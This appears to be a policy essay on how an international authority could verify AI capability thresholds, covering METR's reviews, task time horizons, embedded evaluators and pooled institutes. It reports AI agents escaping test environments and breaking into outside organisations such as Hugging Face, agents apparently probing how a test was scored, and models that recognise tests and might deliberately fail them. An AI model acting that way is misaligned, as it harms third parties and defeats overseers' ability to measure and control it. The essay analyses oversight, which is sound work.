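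Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, even when outsiders have access. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. The two organisations were on good terms and had much the same data, whereas the United States and China would be less likely to settle such a disagreement amicably.

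### The incidents of summer 2026

Agents working on hacking tasks escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August incident report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, beginning in April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the test environments should have been sealed off from the internet.

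Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* describes another case, made public on 23 September, in which an OpenAI model hacked into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may well dispute it.

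These incidents are poor danger signals by the board's standard. The companies were doing permitted and necessary work, since nobody can apply a capability threshold for hacking without testing whether models can hack. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but connecting the attack to a test required OpenAI's records. The signal also came late, because the models could already break into real systems when outsiders first noticed them, whereas a uranium mine would have appeared long before a bomb.

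Even with the records, investigators had trouble establishing what the agents were trying to do. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studied the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR's conclusion about the attacking agents' aims is therefore best treated as provisional.

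A treaty could produce a clearer signal by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access by their AI systems within, say, three days. As in the board's scheme, the purpose of the work would not matter. But such a breach would usually show carelessness, while the board wanted signs that a government was preparing for war. Heavy penalties would also discourage companies from looking for incidents. American aviation partly addresses this problem by generally protecting pilots from penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes to a NASA-run programme.

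Homeland Security News Wire compares the 2026 incidents with the early nuclear age. It doubts that regulation or international cooperation would meaningfully improve AI safety, because nuclear accidents happened despite state control. Those accidents show that control doesn't prevent every mistake, but they are little evidence of whether it reduces the number of mistakes. The board's plan was also meant to stop an arms race, which is a different problem from preventing accidents.

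People may give better warning of deliberate breaches than satellites do. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to find. A hidden training run would leave little for a satellite to photograph, but the engineers involved would know about it. An authority would need to give them a safe way to report it, which would be hard in a police state.

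### How much warning time AI would allow

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests the model on the same ones, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute recently estimated that the time horizon doubles about every four months, though the institute measured a version that requires 80 per cent success. The average doubling time since 2019 is closer to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, models can do tasks 2^(*n*/*d*) times as long after *n* months.

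| Notice | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times as long | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

At the four-month rate, the length of tasks that models can do would double three times during a year's notice. An authority that learned of a model able to do eight-hour tasks would face models able to do 64-hour tasks by the end of that year. Anthropic disclosed its first incident at least three months after it happened, enough time for task length to grow by about 70 per cent.

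The table shows how much models might change while governments deliberate, but not when they would become dangerous. To estimate that, an authority would have to know what horizon a dangerous ability requires. Suppose it is a working month, about 167 hours, and the signal comes when models can do 16-hour tasks. The horizon would then have to double about 3.4 times, which would take roughly 14 months if it doubles every four months and two years if it doubles every seven. The wait would be longer if the task required a success rate above 50%.

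Nobody knows whether a month is the right figure. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear ways to score the result, and a model's horizon in biology or persuasion could be quite different. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the authority would have to extrapolate in the range that mattered.

The rate could change too. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined set of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thought that AI itself caused most of the acceleration and saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic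 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a year's notice would cover 64-fold growth. This case is pessimistic because the four-month estimate probably already includes some of the acceleration.

Governments would also lose part of the warning time deciding who should investigate. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, but it signed agreements with them only two months later, in mid-November, even though everyone involved wanted the arrangement.

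### Who can judge the evidence now

Government institutes have public authority but limited money and staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US Congress gave the institute's American counterpart $10 million for 2024. The British institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies and cannot compel them to cooperate. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse. Its AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the British institute's annual budget.

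Evaluators placed inside companies can see much more. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main published terms follow.

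| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is brought in |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, and no published results on internal-only ones |
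| METR at OpenAI | Not published | First phase covers one large training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not published | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and a researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.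 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. Given the limits on access, that is hard to dispute.

These teams are also tiny, whereas the board had cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant. METR's separate study of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions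 mean other governments would have to take METR's judgement on trust.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. METR accepts no fees from the companies, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that they provide free access and computing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two firms already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

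### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might behave unusually well, or deliberately fail a test of a dangerous ability. Inspectors measuring uranium enrichment do not have this problem, because a sample cannot change its enrichment in response to being measured. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons outsiders need more than the ability to query a finished model.

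Evaluators with deeper access can look for signs of the problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Several developers let METR do this with their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with being tested in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Neither method is conclusive, because a chain of thought may omit things that affect the answer, and researchers may suppress the wrong pattern.

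Evaluators also need early access to models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells monitoring tools and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it. The acceleration at Anthropic also supports early access. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that much harder to believe.

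### Three ways to give an authority enough knowledge

An international laboratory at the frontier would come closest to what the board wanted. Its researchers could discover dangerous abilities themselves and publish evidence that no company could redact. But to keep up, the laboratory would need to train new models regularly. One training run of 10^27 FLOP, a plausible size for a leading model in 2026, would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour, roughly sixteen times the British institute's annual budget.

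The more serious objection is that the laboratory would add to the danger. It would be another competitor in the race, with weights that could be stolen and agents that might escape. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety teams and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, and their agents still reached other people's systems. An international staff would have no obvious advantage in preventing this, and its members could take home what they learned. The objection is much weaker if the laboratory has a monopoly, because it would then replace the dangerous work of others. Without a monopoly, the authority would do better to run a laboratory that studies existing models and improves methods of detection.

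Guaranteed access to private laboratories would cost far less, and voluntary access has already produced results. But under voluntary arrangements a company can choose its evaluators or narrow their access. A treaty would have to give the authority the right to appoint its own staff, interview employees in private, and report in full to member governments even where the public version left material out. METR asked developers in October for private interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Chinese and American companies would be much more reluctant to admit inspectors from each other's countries than Anthropic was to admit a nonprofit from Berkeley. Full access would also show the inspectors how to build better models, so McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a road map would apply to the inspectors' own governments.

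Pooling the work of national institutes would spread the cost and make it harder for one government to control the result. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, formed a network of institutes without China. Several institutes could test the same model independently, much as the IAEA sends samples to laboratories in different countries. If each of three institutes had a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability, all three would miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher because the institutes would share many methods, and a model that could detect one institute's test might detect the others'. The institutes should test on the developer's own servers, since sending them the weights would create more opportunities for theft.

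The AI Futures Project's plan to make all AI research public would solve the problem of redactions and reduce the need for specialist inspectors, but it would also show everyone how to develop dangerous AI.

Combining access with pooled institutes looks like the best of these options while private companies lead frontier development. Each institute would need enough chips and skilled staff to repeat the most important tests, or it would have to accept the companies' accounts of them. If a treaty stopped frontier development altogether, there would eventually be no leading private laboratories to visit, and the authority would need to keep enough expertise to recognise a secret laboratory.
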